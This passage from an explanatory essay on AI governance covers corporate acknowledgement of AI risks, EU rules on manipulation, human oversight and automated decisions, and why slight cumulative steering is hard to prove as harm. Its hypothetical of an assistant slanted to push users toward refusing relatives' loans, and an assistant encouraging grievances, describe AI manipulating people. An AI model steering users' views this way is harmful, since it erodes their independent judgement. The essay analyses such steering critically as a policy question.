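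Few large companies publicly acknowledge the risks of overreliance on AI or loss of human agency. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI, six acknowledged overreliance and four acknowledged the loss of human agency. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 1.5% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge overreliance and 0.4% acknowledge loss of agency. The 0.4% estimate is based entirely on those four companies, since none of the 100 smaller companies in the sample mentioned loss of agency.

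Whether a company mentions a risk doesn't show whether it manages that risk. Saeri and colleagues also sampled only listed companies, which leaves out several leading AI developers. Even so, if a bank or hospital group never mentions overreliance on AI, outsiders cannot judge whether its staff still check the AI's output.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules on these questions, spread over three laws.

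| Rule | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans certain manipulative AI practices | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Requires human oversight of high-risk AI | Delayed until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits decisions made solely by automated means | Applies since May 2018 |
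| Digital Services Act, Articles 25 and 27 | Restrict deceptive interfaces and require platforms to explain their recommenders | Apply since February 2024, and since August 2023 for the first platforms that the EU designated as very large |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a recommender without profiling | Applies since August 2023 for the first ones designated |

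Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a harmful way. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

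Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or assist judges. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because people who knew that their writing assistant was biased still shifted towards its opinions. The duty to make overriding possible is more useful, provided that overseers don't fear losing their jobs for doing it. Most ordinary chatbots and feeds aren't high-risk systems, so Article 14 wouldn't protect the woman or Nadia even if it already applied.

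Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, but in most of these cases people can still ask for a human to review the decision. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it seems that companies could avoid it by having an employee click "approve". But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court recognised that a human at the last step may have little influence, which was also CNIL's concern. Article 22 protects loan applicants, but it doesn't help a bank clerk who is losing her judgement or people who happily delegate their own choices.

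The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. It also requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use a profile of the user. Most people probably stay with the default, and in the experiments on Facebook and X, switching off people's ranked feeds didn't measurably change their political attitudes. So the option gives people some control over what they see, but it probably won't undo much influence. The ban on deceptive interfaces covers platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, but probably not a chatbot's private answer to one user.

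### Harm that is slight and cumulative

The ban in Article 5 suits a case in which an AI tricks an elderly man out of his savings, but it suits most AI steering badly. Suppose 50% of people would refuse a relative's request for a loan, and a slanted assistant raises this to 51%. Among 10 million users facing the choice, that is 100,000 extra refusals. Yet if the assistant never pushes anyone the other way, any particular person who refused would have only about a 2% chance of having done so because of it.

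Someone who had to show that the assistant more likely than not caused her decision to refuse would need to show that it more than doubled the rate of refusals. That is impossible if 50% of people would have refused anyway. If 10% would have, the assistant would have to push the rate above 20%, far more than ordinary nudges achieve. A regulator has an easier task because the ban also covers groups of people and harm that is merely likely. It could rely on an experiment that compares users with and without the slant, although the company holds the data and runs the experiments.

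The regulator would also have to show significant harm. The Act's preamble describes harm mainly in terms of physical or mental health and money. A person who has slowly become harsher towards her brother may have lost something important without being ill or poorer. The preamble does mention harms that accumulate over time, in connection with exploiting vulnerable people, but each change to a feed may look trivial by itself, and people change over several years for many other reasons. Nobody designed Nadia's assistant to encourage grievances, so its developer could also argue that it used no "purposefully manipulative" technique.

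In July 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI called for the governance of systems of influence. Rules for whole systems would make sense because they can apply without first identifying an injured person. A law could require a company to test how a year of using its assistant affects people's views and skills, and to publish the results. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommenders pose to society each year and to give approved researchers access to some of their data. Extending those duties to widely used assistants seems more promising than stretching Article 5 to cover them. It would also help fill the gap in long-term evidence that the panel identified.
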